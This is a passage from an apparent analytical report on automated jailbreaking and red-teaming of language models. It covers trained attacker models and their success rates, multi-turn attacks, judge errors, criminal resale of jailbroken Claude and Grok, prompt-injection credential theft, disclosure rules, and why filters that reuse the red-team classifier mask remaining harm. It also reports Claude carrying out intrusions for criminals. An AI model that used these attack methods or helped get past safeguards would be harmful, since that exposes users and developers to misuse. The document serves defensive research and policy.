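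The attacker model's skill carried over less reliably to new kinds of task. Yin and colleagues had trained it only on the GitHub cases. Against GPT-6-Luna, it succeeded within ten attempts in 80% of those cases and in about 32% of the other two groups combined. Against DeepSeek-v4-flash, it did about equally well in all three groups. Against GPT-5.6-Terra, it succeeded in 45.0% of cases on the first benchmark and 29.9% on a second benchmark with different tasks. Its training included attacks on Terra, so the change of tasks alone probably explains the drop.

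Updating a model may weaken an existing attacker without making it useless. The attacker's success rate within ten attempts fell from 35.5% on Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2 to 22.0% on version 1.3, which Meta had described as more resistant to injection. After Yin and colleagues trained the attacker further against version 1.2, its success rate rose to 82.3% on that version and 73.9% on version 1.3, which it had never trained against.

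In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft trained models to jailbreak GPT-4.1, using a method they call AdvGRPO. Their best attacker, an open model with 14 billion parameters, could converse with the target for up to five turns and see its replies. On two standard sets of harmful requests, it succeeded between 82% and 93% of the time against three models it had not been trained against.

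Those three models were Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, all small and open-weight. The attacker had practised on a larger commercial model, so transferring to these smaller ones was probably easier than the reverse. GPT-4.1 was not a difficult target either, since the same 14-billion-parameter model succeeded against it on about 60% of requests in conversation even before training. The results show that an attacker can learn to adapt to unfamiliar models, but they are weak evidence about the best-defended commercial ones.

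Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested a possible shortcut. Commercial and open models often refuse to write attacks, so an outsider might simply take a model whose refusals someone has removed. This worked poorly. The table shows results against GPT-4.1 for versions of the same 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-14B, on one set of requests:

| Attacker | Single prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
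| Original model | 23.3% | 59.1% |
| Refusals removed | 22.5% | 52.5% |
| Trained to attack | 79.1% | 90.0% |

Removing the refusals did not help here and may have made the attackers less effective. A version of Llama-3.1-8B without refusals succeeded less than 15% of the time in either format. A version of GPT-4o that had learned to comply with harmful requests did no better with ordinary instructions, though it reached 45.8% on one set of requests when it followed an established multi-turn strategy. In these tests, the attackers lacked skill rather than willingness. That may not hold for stronger models, since Hagendorff and colleagues found that large reasoning models could run attacks from written instructions alone.

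### Longer conversations

An attacker model can also hold a conversation with its target, building each message on the last reply. Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems, compared single prompts with multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Depending on the model, single prompts succeeded 2.19% to 64.91% of the time and multi-turn attacks 7.89% to 88.30% of the time.

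On many models, multi-turn attacks succeeded much more often than single prompts. The success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% on GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% on Gemini 3 Pro. The Claude models refused nearly all single prompts, but between 11% and 16% of multi-turn attacks on them succeeded. On Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, however, the rate fell from 34.05% to 7.89%, and on Nova Lite it fell by almost 35 percentage points. A model's resistance to single prompts is evidently a poor predictor of its resistance to multi-turn attacks.

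The falls are hard to explain if both tests made similar demands, but Cisco used separate collections of single prompts and conversations, so some of the difference may come from what was requested in each. The multi-turn figures also rest on far fewer examples, with 1,456 conversations across all the models compared with 30,090 single prompts. Cisco has a commercial interest in concluding that models need outside protection, although the figures for Amazon's models show that it didn't publish only results that favour this conclusion.

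A conversation also gives the attacker more chances. Five independent attempts at 2.74% each would succeed 13% of the time, about half the rate Cisco measured on GPT-5.4. If the two collections were similarly difficult, the conversations must have helped in some way beyond providing extra chances. In the results from Bullwinkel and colleagues, however, extra chances alone could explain the improvement. Their untrained attacker succeeded on 23.3% of requests with a single prompt and 59.1% with conversations, while five independent attempts at the single-prompt rate would succeed 73% of the time.

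A better test would give both methods the same requests and the same number of replies from the target. Until someone runs this test on current closed models, it's reasonable to think that conversation helps against some of them, but how much it helps is uncertain.

A customer's choice of model settings can affect an attack's success as much as the attacker's method does. Multi-turn attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88.30% of the time with its reasoning mode off and 43.47% with it on. Reasoning made much less difference in the injection tests by Yin and colleagues, where raising GPT-5.6-Terra's reasoning effort from low to high lowered the success rate within ten attempts from 48.4% to 43.6%.

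### Paying for queries and getting started

Attacking at scale is only worthwhile if the successes are worth more than the attempts cost. If each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with average probability $p$, the average cost of a success is $c/p$. For an attacker who doesn't mind which cases succeed, the success rates in the first table imply about 1.4 attempts per success on DeepSeek-v4-flash, 5 on GPT-6-Luna and 34 on GPT-5.6-Sol. The cost can be many times higher for an attacker who needs a particular case to succeed.

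Attempts can be cheap. PAIR, which revises failed prompts, cost about three US cents per success against an old open model. Attacks on the best-defended models tend to need more attempts, and each attempt can cost more. Yin and colleagues say that GPT-5.6-Sol was considerably more expensive to query than GPT-5.6-Terra and that they couldn't afford to train their attacker against Sol, but they give no prices. A criminal organisation or a government might be able to afford attacks that a university group can't.

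Strong targets also make training difficult, because an attacker that learns from its successes learns nothing if it never succeeds. When Yin and colleagues trained a fresh attacker directly against GPT-5.6-Luna or GPT-5.6-Terra with either of two existing methods, its final success rate was 0%. They found a way around this problem for both models, and their final attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 93.8% of cases on Luna and 45.0% on Terra.

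The same logic gives some reason to worry about GPT-5.6-Sol. A success rate of 7.3% within ten attempts is low, but it gives an attacker some successes to learn from. Yin and colleagues point out that their attacker started at a similar rate on Terra, 6.1%, before training raised it to 45.0%. They didn't run the experiment on Sol, which could be more resistant.

### Rate limits and banned accounts

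Companies can limit how many queries a customer sends and close accounts that break their rules. Both should hinder large attacks, but these studies don't measure how much. Some do show that researchers can send very large numbers of harmful prompts. Feng and colleagues tested three attacks on GPT-4.1-mini with 1,000 attempts at each of 159 requests, which takes 159,000 prompts per attack. However, several of these researchers worked at Microsoft and may have had more generous access than a new customer would.

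Low success rates should make an attacker easier to notice. An attack that works 3% of the time fails about 32 times for each success, and a company that counts suspicious requests per account sees those failures too. An attack that works 70% of the time fails less than once per success. Practising on a surrogate model further reduces the number of failures the company can see.

Banning accounts is less effective against prompt injection. The malicious text reaches the model through an innocent user's account, so a ban would punish the victim. The attacker needs an account only to test attacks, and can test them on a different model if they transfer.

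### Many prompts, few tricks

Attacker models can generate many prompts from very few ideas. The attackers that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained came to rely on one kind of attack, as in the earlier experiments on success and diversity. For nearly every request, they presented the harmful task as research for the same sort of story and changed only the details.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods meant to make a model's wording less predictable. One made the attacks somewhat more varied but lowered their success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%, and most of the added variety was superficial. The other left both success and variety almost unchanged. They conclude that an attacker would need a reward for new strategies, because new wording isn't enough.

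This sameness makes an outsider's large campaign fragile, because a company that teaches its model to recognise one kind of story may defeat most of a million prompts at once. The sameness may also explain some of the flattening in the repetition results, since attempts 11 to 100 mostly repeat the approach of the first ten. The protection isn't permanent, because an outsider can combine several attackers or train one to look for new strategies, but either option adds to the cost of the campaign.

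### Finding the real successes

Somebody also has to find the successful attacks among the failures, and automatic judges make more mistakes as the number of replies grows. In a hypothetical example from Nguyen and colleagues, a judge wrongly flags 1% of failed attempts as successes. If it checks 50 failed replies to each request and its errors are independent, it will wrongly report at least one success for 39.5% of requests.

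Judge errors affect research as well as attacks. Over 1,000 attempts, a judge that mistakes one in a thousand failed replies for a success would report success on 63% of requests for which every attempt failed. The very high success rates that Feng and colleagues report after 1,000 attempts may therefore include many false positives. For one attack on one model, their two judges produced success rates of 97.55% and 87.99%.

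False alarms waste an attacker's effort. Suppose an attacker model collects a million replies, of which 1% are real successes, and the judge flags all of them, along with 5.8% of the failures. That was the false-alarm rate of the best judge on one dataset in Mu's comparison. The judge would flag 10,000 successes and about 57,000 failures, so only about one flagged reply in seven would be useful. One person spending a minute on each flagged reply would need about 28 working weeks to read them all.

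A second judge could remove many of the false alarms, but probably not as many as its error rate suggests, because similar replies tend to fool both judges. Judging errors are the biggest problem for dangerous technical information, because an outsider who needs a model's help with a procedure may not be able to tell a correct answer from a confident mistake. They limit large-scale prompt injection much less, because its results are often easy to check.

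### How good are the answers?

Even when a jailbreak really succeeds, the answer may be less useful than an ordinary one from the same model. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic measured it using 28 jailbreaks and five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly on biology. They asked Claude models the same questions with and without each jailbreak and compared the number of correct answers. The questions were harmless tests of knowledge and reasoning, so the results measure how well a model performs under a jailbreak, whether or not that jailbreak would get past its refusals.

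Jailbreaking reduced accuracy much more in the weaker model than in the stronger one. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its baseline accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. In four of the five tests, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored within a few percentage points of what the previous model, Opus 4.5, scored without a jailbreak.

Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks hid the request in some kind of code, which the weaker models often failed to decode. Jailbreaks in ordinary language reduced performance much less, with single-digit losses for every model above Haiku. This matters for automated attacks because most of the attacker models discussed here write readable prompts. Jailbreaks that added more text also tended to reduce performance more, so a short, plain prompt will usually preserve more of the target's ability.

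The jailbreaks lowered performance more on tasks that need reasoning than on tasks that need recall. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the test that depended most on reasoning and 12.0% on the one that depended least. In a preliminary experiment with a version of Opus 4.6 that doesn't refuse, some jailbreaks lowered performance by 40% on a task that required the model to act over many steps. An attacker may therefore lose almost no performance when asking for a fact, but a good deal when asking a model to carry out a long project.

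Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on this loss when arguing that a model is safe. They tested each jailbreak with ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score. This reflects what a determined attacker would do, but probably understates the loss for a careless one. Still, the trend is unfavourable for defenders, because jailbreaks cause the smallest loss in the models whose help would be most dangerous.

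## How large is the misuse risk, and should attacker models be published?

A jailbroken commercial model can keep most of its ability, which makes it useful to criminals. Investigators documented several criminal uses of commercial models in 2026, and in two of the best-described cases the jailbreak seems to have been written by hand. Attacker models may therefore have added little to the risk so far, although an outsider who used one carefully would be hard to detect.

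### Three advantages for outsiders

Perez and colleagues argued in 2022 that outsiders have three advantages over a company's own testers. First, outsiders need only one attack to succeed, while the company has to defend against all of them, and the range of possible prompts is enormous. Second, outsiders may look for a kind of harm that the company never tested for. Third, attacks often transfer between models, so outsiders can try prompts that worked on one model against the next. Even prompts that fail on the new model can serve as training data for an attacker model.

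The same paper lists advantages for the company, which can test without query limits, inspect the model's parameters and training data, and fix faults before anyone outside sees the model. Perez and colleagues thought this last advantage was perhaps the most important. Outsiders still have their own advantages, but they start with a model that the company has already attacked and had a chance to fix.

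### When is one success enough?

For some goals, one successful attack is enough, as when a prompt injection makes an agent send a password to a stranger. But a user who wants help with a weapon or a cyberattack may get nothing from one harmful reply that wasn't already available.

A draft scale from Anthropic for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks takes this into account. Its five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), are based on four factors: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack, and how easily they could obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated 0 regardless of the other factors. A jailbreak also scores lower if only some of its outputs work and an expert has to pick them out.

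Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. In its example, no other tool could find the flaw at that time, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have rated as severe. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today, even with identical model behaviour, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

A case in June 2026 tested this reasoning. Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of Anthropic's most capable hacking model, and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The US government responded with export controls three days after the model's release, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

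Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published while the model was still offline, describes the severity as contested. But the episode shows that a single successful jailbreak can seriously harm a company even if it helps no attacker.

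Many serious harms also require more than one answer. Suppose a project needs useful answers to ten requests. If a jailbreak has an independent 70% chance of working on each, it will work on all ten about 3% of the time. If the chance is 95%, that rises to about 60%. This is one reason developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests.

Expert testers have found universal jailbreaks in leading models. CNAS reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found one for GPT-5.5 within six hours. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. But defences can make such jailbreaks rarer. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that 1,700 hours of red teaming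 had produced no universal jailbreak against one of its defences, although testers found narrower ones.

The objection that a successful reply seldom leads to real harm applies well to narrow jailbreaks but less well to universal ones. Even with a universal jailbreak, a user may lack the skill, equipment or intent to act on the answers. Counting harmful replies therefore exaggerates the attacker's advantage, though that advantage is real.

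### Untested harms and attacks that carry over

The second premise, that outsiders may find harms nobody tested for, was more worrying when developers relied on a single classifier for offensive language. Companies now look for many more kinds of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) groups cases from December 2025 to August 2026 into seven areas, including cyber operations, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. An outsider is therefore unlikely to find a whole category of misuse that no company has considered.

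Gaps can still exist between the categories. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, for example, don't cover most fraud and scams. Anthropic says other classifiers block some of the activities that the cybersecurity classifiers don't cover, and that it doesn't consider others harmful. Dividing the work this way is reasonable, but a company that does so has to test the whole system as well as each classifier.

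The transfer experiments give mixed evidence on the third premise, because attacks carry over much less reliably to the best-defended models. Single cases can also be hard to interpret, as an example from July 2026 shows. According to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), researchers at the security company Mindgard found that a jailbreak that had made ChatGPT generate graphic images also worked on Grok. But Grok may simply have been an easier target, since its terms of service warn that its outputs may be sexual or violent, and it produced such images with little or no instruction.

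Transfer can also help defenders. If one jailbreak works on several companies' models, a single report could let all of them fix it, provided the first company to receive the report shares it.

### Two criminal services

On 13 March 2026, a Russian-speaking user called Trim posted a guide to jailbreaking Claude on a cybercrime forum. On 21 June, Trim returned with AI Pentest Checker, a product that scans websites for security flaws. According to *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026), written for the security company Cato Networks, the tool uses Claude Opus 4.8 to work on critical flaws and another developer's model, GLM-5, to write reports about exploiting them, along with fourteen other scanning tools.

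The product automates attacks on websites, but nothing in the report suggests that Trim automated the attack on Claude. The guide explained how to jailbreak the model by hand, and Maor does not mention an attacker model.

Much of this account rests on Trim's own posts. Maor names no victims or paying customers. Trim was offering free access to the first fifty testers and looking for business partners, so the tool may have had few users. It's also unclear how much Claude added to the fourteen other tools. Maor considers Trim's claimed use of leaked instructions from Fable 5 a significant escalation, but Anthropic says it publishes such instructions itself and doesn't regard their exposure as a cybersecurity risk.

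Kriminal, a website that investigators exposed in August 2026, sells access to what it calls an uncensored model for $12.99 to $99 a month. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* reports that the site has no model of its own. The site's code lists xAI's Grok as the main model, with Mistral and Llama models for some specialist tasks. The site also offers Claude, but the code doesn't show how the operators get access to it.

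The operators use one fixed jailbreak prompt for every request, and ThreatDown mentions no attacker model. The report doesn't rule out that someone wrote the prompt with a model's help, but a service that reuses one prompt doesn't need a model that keeps writing new ones.

Kriminal claims more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. Even if those figures are accurate, they come to only about eight messages per user. ThreatDown doesn't say what customers did with the answers or whether anyone was harmed. The code is fairly strong evidence that Kriminal resells Grok. The chatbot also named Grok when the investigators asked, but they point out that its operators could have programmed any answer.

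Neither business is the first of its kind. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes a similar Grok-based tool that appeared on a crime forum in February 2025. The security company Rapid7 says that many criminal AI services are short-lived, deceptive or rebranded, but that demand for them is real. Cato Networks, ThreatDown and Rapid7 all sell protection against such threats, so they have a reason to make the market sound large.

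### Stolen access and larger operations

Anthropic's misuse report describes much more serious operations. In one, a Russian espionage group used Claude throughout its attacks on more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In another, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters used Claude to steal data and extort companies. People chose the targets, but Claude often carried out the intrusions itself. These operations used automated attackers against ordinary computer systems, which is different from using an attacker model to jailbreak Claude.

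The closest match to the 2022 warning is a large-scale attack on AI systems by a Russian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50020. The group used prompt injection to steal credentials from an AI company, then tried the same method, with small changes for each target, on about thirty others in roughly four days. Anthropic doesn't say whether a model wrote the injections or how many of the thirty attacks worked. The group wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and never got it.

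Several groups also stole API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a paid model. One hacktivist campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. A stolen key gives an attacker free computing power and makes the activity appear to come from the key's owner. Stolen keys also weaken two of the defences against large campaigns, because the attacker can spread queries over many accounts and loses little when a company closes one.

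Anthropic says these are its most notable cases, not typical ones, so they can't show how common misuse is. They also include only activity the company detected. Someone who trained an attacker model on a surrogate and sent Claude only the best prompts would produce fewer suspicious failures and might never appear in such a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models, which a company might not detect either.

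The risk from misuse of commercial models is therefore serious, particularly in hacking. Attacker models probably add much less risk for now, because criminals can often use a hand-written jailbreak, a stolen key or an open model instead. SiliconANGLE reports that ThreatDown counted 6,644 openly available models with labels such as "uncensored", which users downloaded more than 22 million times in 30 days. Most of those downloads may have been harmless, but they show how easily someone can avoid a commercial model's refusals. Attacker models would matter more if companies learned to stop hand-written jailbreaks but not automated ones.

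### What developers and researchers publish

OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally and keeps it separate from the models it deploys, so that adversaries can't get its malicious abilities. But it did publish a description of how it trained GPT-Red. In 2024 it had already published research by Beutel and colleagues on training an attacker to find more varied attacks.

Academic groups tend to release more. Zou and colleagues, for example, published the code for their gradient search after sharing preliminary results with the affected companies. Some companies have released attack data too. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues released 38,961 attacks from Anthropic's early red teaming and described their methods in detail, hoping to help researchers agree on shared standards.

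Independent jailbreakers also have to decide whether to publish their methods. In July 2026, Pliny the Liberator announced a method that supposedly worked on all major models and said the details would stay private so that they could be disclosed to the developers. The announcement alone doesn't show that the method worked. In June, Pliny had claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 and posted screenshots, but an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post didn't demonstrate a jailbreak of its safeguards.

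The two announcements illustrate the problem. If a jailbreaker publishes the full prompt, anyone can check it, but they can also use it. If the jailbreaker withholds it, the public has to decide whether to believe the jailbreaker, who gains attention from success, or the company, which would be embarrassed by it.

### The case for and against release

Reproducibility is a strong reason to release attacker models. Reported success rates can vary greatly with the judge, the number of attempts and the choice of requests, and outsiders often can't separate these effects without the code. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the GPT-Red experiments with GPT-Red itself. A company could instead give selected testers private access, as OpenAI did when it let the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine ChatGPT Agent early, but the company can withdraw it. According to *Policy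 Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about security research, Anthropic paused external safety testing in early September 2026.

Publishing attacker models could also improve defences. A small company that builds a product on someone else's model probably can't train a strong attacker, but it could use a public one to test the product before release. Developers can also block attacks once they know about them. Within about two weeks of the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. Anthropic needed only a private report to do this, so the example supports disclosure to developers more than it supports publication.

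The main argument against release is that people who couldn't build an attacker model could still use one. Trim's guide drew immediate interest, and another forum user confirmed in a detailed reply that the methods worked. Kriminal sells a jailbreak to customers who need no skill. Anthropic's draft scale reflects the same concern, because it gives the top score for ease of discovery to any technique that is already public and the lowest to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential.

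Supporters of release can reply that such people already have hand-written jailbreaks and uncensored open models. This is a good reply for weak attacker models and old methods. It is less convincing for an attacker model that jailbreaks current commercial models, since Kriminal's operators evidently thought Grok was worth paying for even though they could have used an uncensored open model for everything.

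The comparison with computer security also has limits. Security researchers have long published software flaws after giving the developer time to fix them, and Anthropic argues that this practice helps defenders more than attackers. But a patch usually fixes a particular flaw for good, while blocking one jailbreak may leave similar ones open. A trained attacker model makes this worse because it can search for those that remain.

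Whether to publish an attacker model depends on what the release would give its users. PAIR, which revises failed prompts, needs no training, so a competent programmer could probably rebuild it from the paper, and withholding the code would achieve little. Most of GPT-Red's value, however, lies in parameters that took enormous computing power to produce, and a description of the method doesn't give outsiders that power. OpenAI's choice to publish the method and withhold the model therefore seems sensible.

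For attacker models between these extremes, delaying release is a reasonable compromise. Researchers could publish their method, overall results and scoring code immediately, share the trained attacker privately with affected developers and independent testers, and release it publicly when it no longer works well on current commercial models. Until then, some findings would be hard to check. The delay also wouldn't protect people who keep using old models, and someone could train a released attacker further against a newer target, as Yin and colleagues did with theirs.

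### Rules for outside testers

A researcher who tests a commercial model for jailbreaks usually breaks its terms of service, even when the aim is to report a fault. SpaceXAI's policy for Grok, for example, bans "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection", according to SiliconANGLE, and separately bans reselling Grok's outputs. The jailbreaking ban gives SpaceXAI grounds to close Kriminal's accounts, but neither company has said publicly whether that happened.

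Security researchers often rely on a safe harbour, a company's promise not to punish people who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that these promises may not clearly cover jailbreaks, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary security programmes. Researchers with attacker models would need especially clear protection because they may send thousands of harmful prompts, which looks just like a real attack to the company. A useful safe harbour would include a limit on queries, the account a tester may use, and instructions for handling harmful answers.

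Companies can't waive the criminal law, so some protection has to come from governments. *Policy Pulse* lists a proposed change to the UK's Computer Misuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, among current policies that affect security research.

Even a researcher with legal protection may have nowhere to send a finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that in August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both ran reward programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Researchers had to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept the company's severity rating. Anthropic's agreement barred them from discussing even resolved jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's consent.

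Such an agreement stops a researcher from publishing a dangerous prompt before the company can block it. But it can also prevent them from warning another company whose model has the same weakness, which is a serious drawback if jailbreaks transfer. Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 avoids this problem. Anyone can submit a finding without signing such an agreement, report it to other companies and publish it after agreeing on the timing. The programme doesn't pay, however, and it covers only one model and one kind of harm.

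Researchers had worse options at Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several fields. It relied on feedback buttons in its products, which give researchers no way to describe the method. SpaceXAI offered an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The two authors suggest that some companies may avoid acknowledging reports because a record of known faults could help someone sue them.

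They propose that each company accept reports all year, publish its severity criteria and limit its non-disclosure agreements. Researchers could then describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period, and could tell governments and other affected companies straight away. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to check reports, alert every affected company at once and publish statistics on how quickly each one responds. The clearinghouse would also let someone other than the jailbreaker and the developer test claims like Pliny's without making the method public.

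Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, an early attempt to extend that system to AI. The open-source tool sends reports of AI flaws to the center, but companies can choose not to take part.

CNAS would give a similar job to CAISI and the National Security Agency. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and decide when the public could learn about it. The agencies might get quicker cooperation from companies and could handle dangerous material more securely. But they could also keep a finding secret indefinitely, which the waiting period in the other proposal is meant to prevent. For that reason, researchers who already distrust company agreements might not consider government control an improvement.

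Either body would also need to check who was submitting reports and protect the ones it held. One of the criminals in Anthropic's misuse report claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that they had also extorted. The same person appeared to search other people's reports for ways to attack specific targets. A store of working jailbreaks for every major model would be even more attractive to attackers.

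## Can a deployer filter outputs with the classifier that found the failures?

A company that attacks its own product with an attacker model already has a classifier that recognises harmful replies, because the attack needs a judge. The simplest precaution is to keep that classifier running after release as an output filter. If $r(x,y)$ is its score for reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $t$ is the threshold for blocking, the user sees

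$$y_{\text{shown}} = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } r(x,y) < t \\ \text{a refusal} & \text{if } r(x,y) \ge t \end{cases}$$

Every failure that the red team recorded scored above the classifier's threshold, so the filter would block all of those replies. The company doesn't have to retrain the model, so it can turn on the filter the same day and won't accidentally make the model worse at something else. The classifier can also be small. The one Perez and colleagues used in 2022 had 1.4 billion parameters, half a percent of the size of the target model. They also suggest a cruder filter, a blacklist of phrases that often appear in offensive replies, because it too needs no retraining.

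Filtering outputs with the classifier that found the failures is worthwhile, but once the filter is running, the deployer can't use the same classifier to measure how well the product behaves.

### Why the filter always passes its own test

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives 500,000 replies, of which 20,000 are harmful. The classifier catches 80% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Before the company installs the filter, a test with this classifier reports 20,800 failures, of which 16,000 are real and 4,800 are false alarms. That total is close to the true 20,000, so the classifier looks more accurate than it is.

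With the filter on, the same test finds zero failures because the filter blocks every reply the test would count as one. Yet 4,000 harmful replies still reach users, and the filter also blocks 4,800 good answers. The share of harmful replies among those shown has fallen from 4% to about 0.8%. This is an improvement, but the test result would have been zero regardless of how much the filter helped.

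The problem is smaller if the judge is a program that checks for exactly what the company wants to prevent. Perez and colleagues searched their chatbot's replies for anything formatted like a US social security number and found 825 different numbers. Only 32 were in the training data, and all but one of those appeared to be fake, so almost all the matches were false alarms if the aim was to find leaked personal data. Using the same search as a filter would do little damage, because users rarely need a chatbot to make up social security numbers. Harms such as offensive language or dangerous advice have no fixed format, so a classifier has to estimate whether a reply contains them and will miss some.

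### Moving the threshold

Perez and colleagues point out that a lower threshold means fewer missed failures but more false alarms. The table extends the invented example to two other thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmful replies caught | Harmless replies flagged | Harmful replies shown | Good answers lost | Failures reported by the same classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.2% | 8,000 | 960 | 0 |
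| Middle | 80% | 1% | 4,000 | 4,800 | 0 |
| Low | 95% | 6% | 1,000 | 28,800 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle blocks another 4,000 harmful replies and another 3,840 good answers, or about one good answer for each harmful reply. Lowering it from middle to low blocks 3,000 more harmful replies and 24,000 more good answers, or eight for each harmful reply. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm; it might be for instructions on making a nerve agent, but hardly for mild rudeness. The last column is zero at every threshold, so it doesn't help in choosing one.

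A threshold that works well in red teaming can be a bad choice for a product, because ordinary users ask for harmful things far less often than an attacker model does. If one reply in 10,000 is harmful, 500,000 replies include 50 harmful ones. At the middle threshold, the filter would stop 40 of them and block about 5,000 good answers, or 125 for each harmful reply it stopped. A company therefore has to measure false alarms on ordinary traffic.

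### What the attacker model doesn't look for

The red team is also least likely to find the 4,000 missed replies, because training steers an attacker model away from harm that the classifier misses. Suppose one kind of question draws harmful replies 30% of the time and the classifier scores those replies at 0.9. Another kind draws harmful replies 60% of the time, but the classifier scores them at 0.1. If harmless replies score zero, the first kind earns an average reward of 0.27 and the second only 0.06. Training will push the attacker toward the first kind, although the second draws harmful replies twice as often. The filter then blocks the harmful replies to the first kind but lets the harmful replies to the second reach users.

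Running the attacker again on the filtered product doesn't solve this. If the reward is a yes or no from the same classifier at the same threshold, every attempt now fails and the attacker has nothing to learn from. If the reward is the classifier's score, training will push the attacker towards replies just below the threshold, and replies that score 0.1 will still get little reward, even if they are harmful. An outsider who wants harmful replies doesn't have this limitation, because they can judge the replies in some other way.

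To measure the filter, the company needs labels from another source. In the example, if people read a random sample of 1,000 replies that the filter let through, they should find about eight harmful ones. That would be enough to show that the true number isn't zero, but the estimate of the total could easily be off by a third or more. Sampling works much less well when harm is rare. If 10 harmful replies remain among 495,000, people would have to read about 50,000 to find one. In that case, the company has to search for failures with human red-teamers or an attacker model that a different judge rewards.

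A second judge can also reduce how many replies people have to read. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it would flag 3,200 of the 4,000 missed replies, along with about 4,750 harmless ones. People could then check about 8,000 replies instead of nearly half a million. In practice it would probably find far fewer than 3,200, because similar classifiers tend to make the same mistakes.

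Adding a good second judge to the filter will usually catch more harm, but the company would then need a third judge for measurement. At least one judge, or a group of human labellers, has to stay out of both the filter and the attacker's reward.

### Filters built for the purpose

Anthropic trained its best-known filters from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, rather than adapting them from red-team judges (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). For example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, but purifying restricted chemicals is not. A model without safety training writes requests and replies for each category. Developers add translations, paraphrases and jailbreak attempts from an attacker model, then train one classifier to check prompts and another to check replies. The reply classifier scores the unfinished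 text after each token, so it can stop a reply partway through.

This method can cover kinds of harm that no attacker has found yet, because the examples come from the written categories. Some shared errors can remain, because if the model that writes the examples misunderstands a category, the classifier will learn the same misunderstanding.

For the main test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, and about 183 took an active part. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. The researchers estimate that they spent more than 3,000 hours on it. A separate grader compared each answer with a list of key facts taken from the answers of a model without safeguards, and an answer counted if it earned at least half as many points as that model's answers. None of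 the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions.

The grader also made mistakes. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports mostly exploited the grading rather than the filter, for instance with replies that scored points by being very long. They believe many of these replies were much less useful than their scores suggest. In this case the grader's errors made the filter look worse than it was, which is a safer mistake than reporting zero failures. A test of the classifier alone would have missed one apparent universal jailbreak, which turned out to be a bug that let the product show some text after the classifier had flagged it.

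The main weakness of this result is that the filter refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which is too much for a commercial chatbot. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a second version, with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content, and limited it to chemical weapons. They set its thresholds to catch as many jailbreaks as possible while keeping false alarms on public collections of harmless prompts within a fixed limit.

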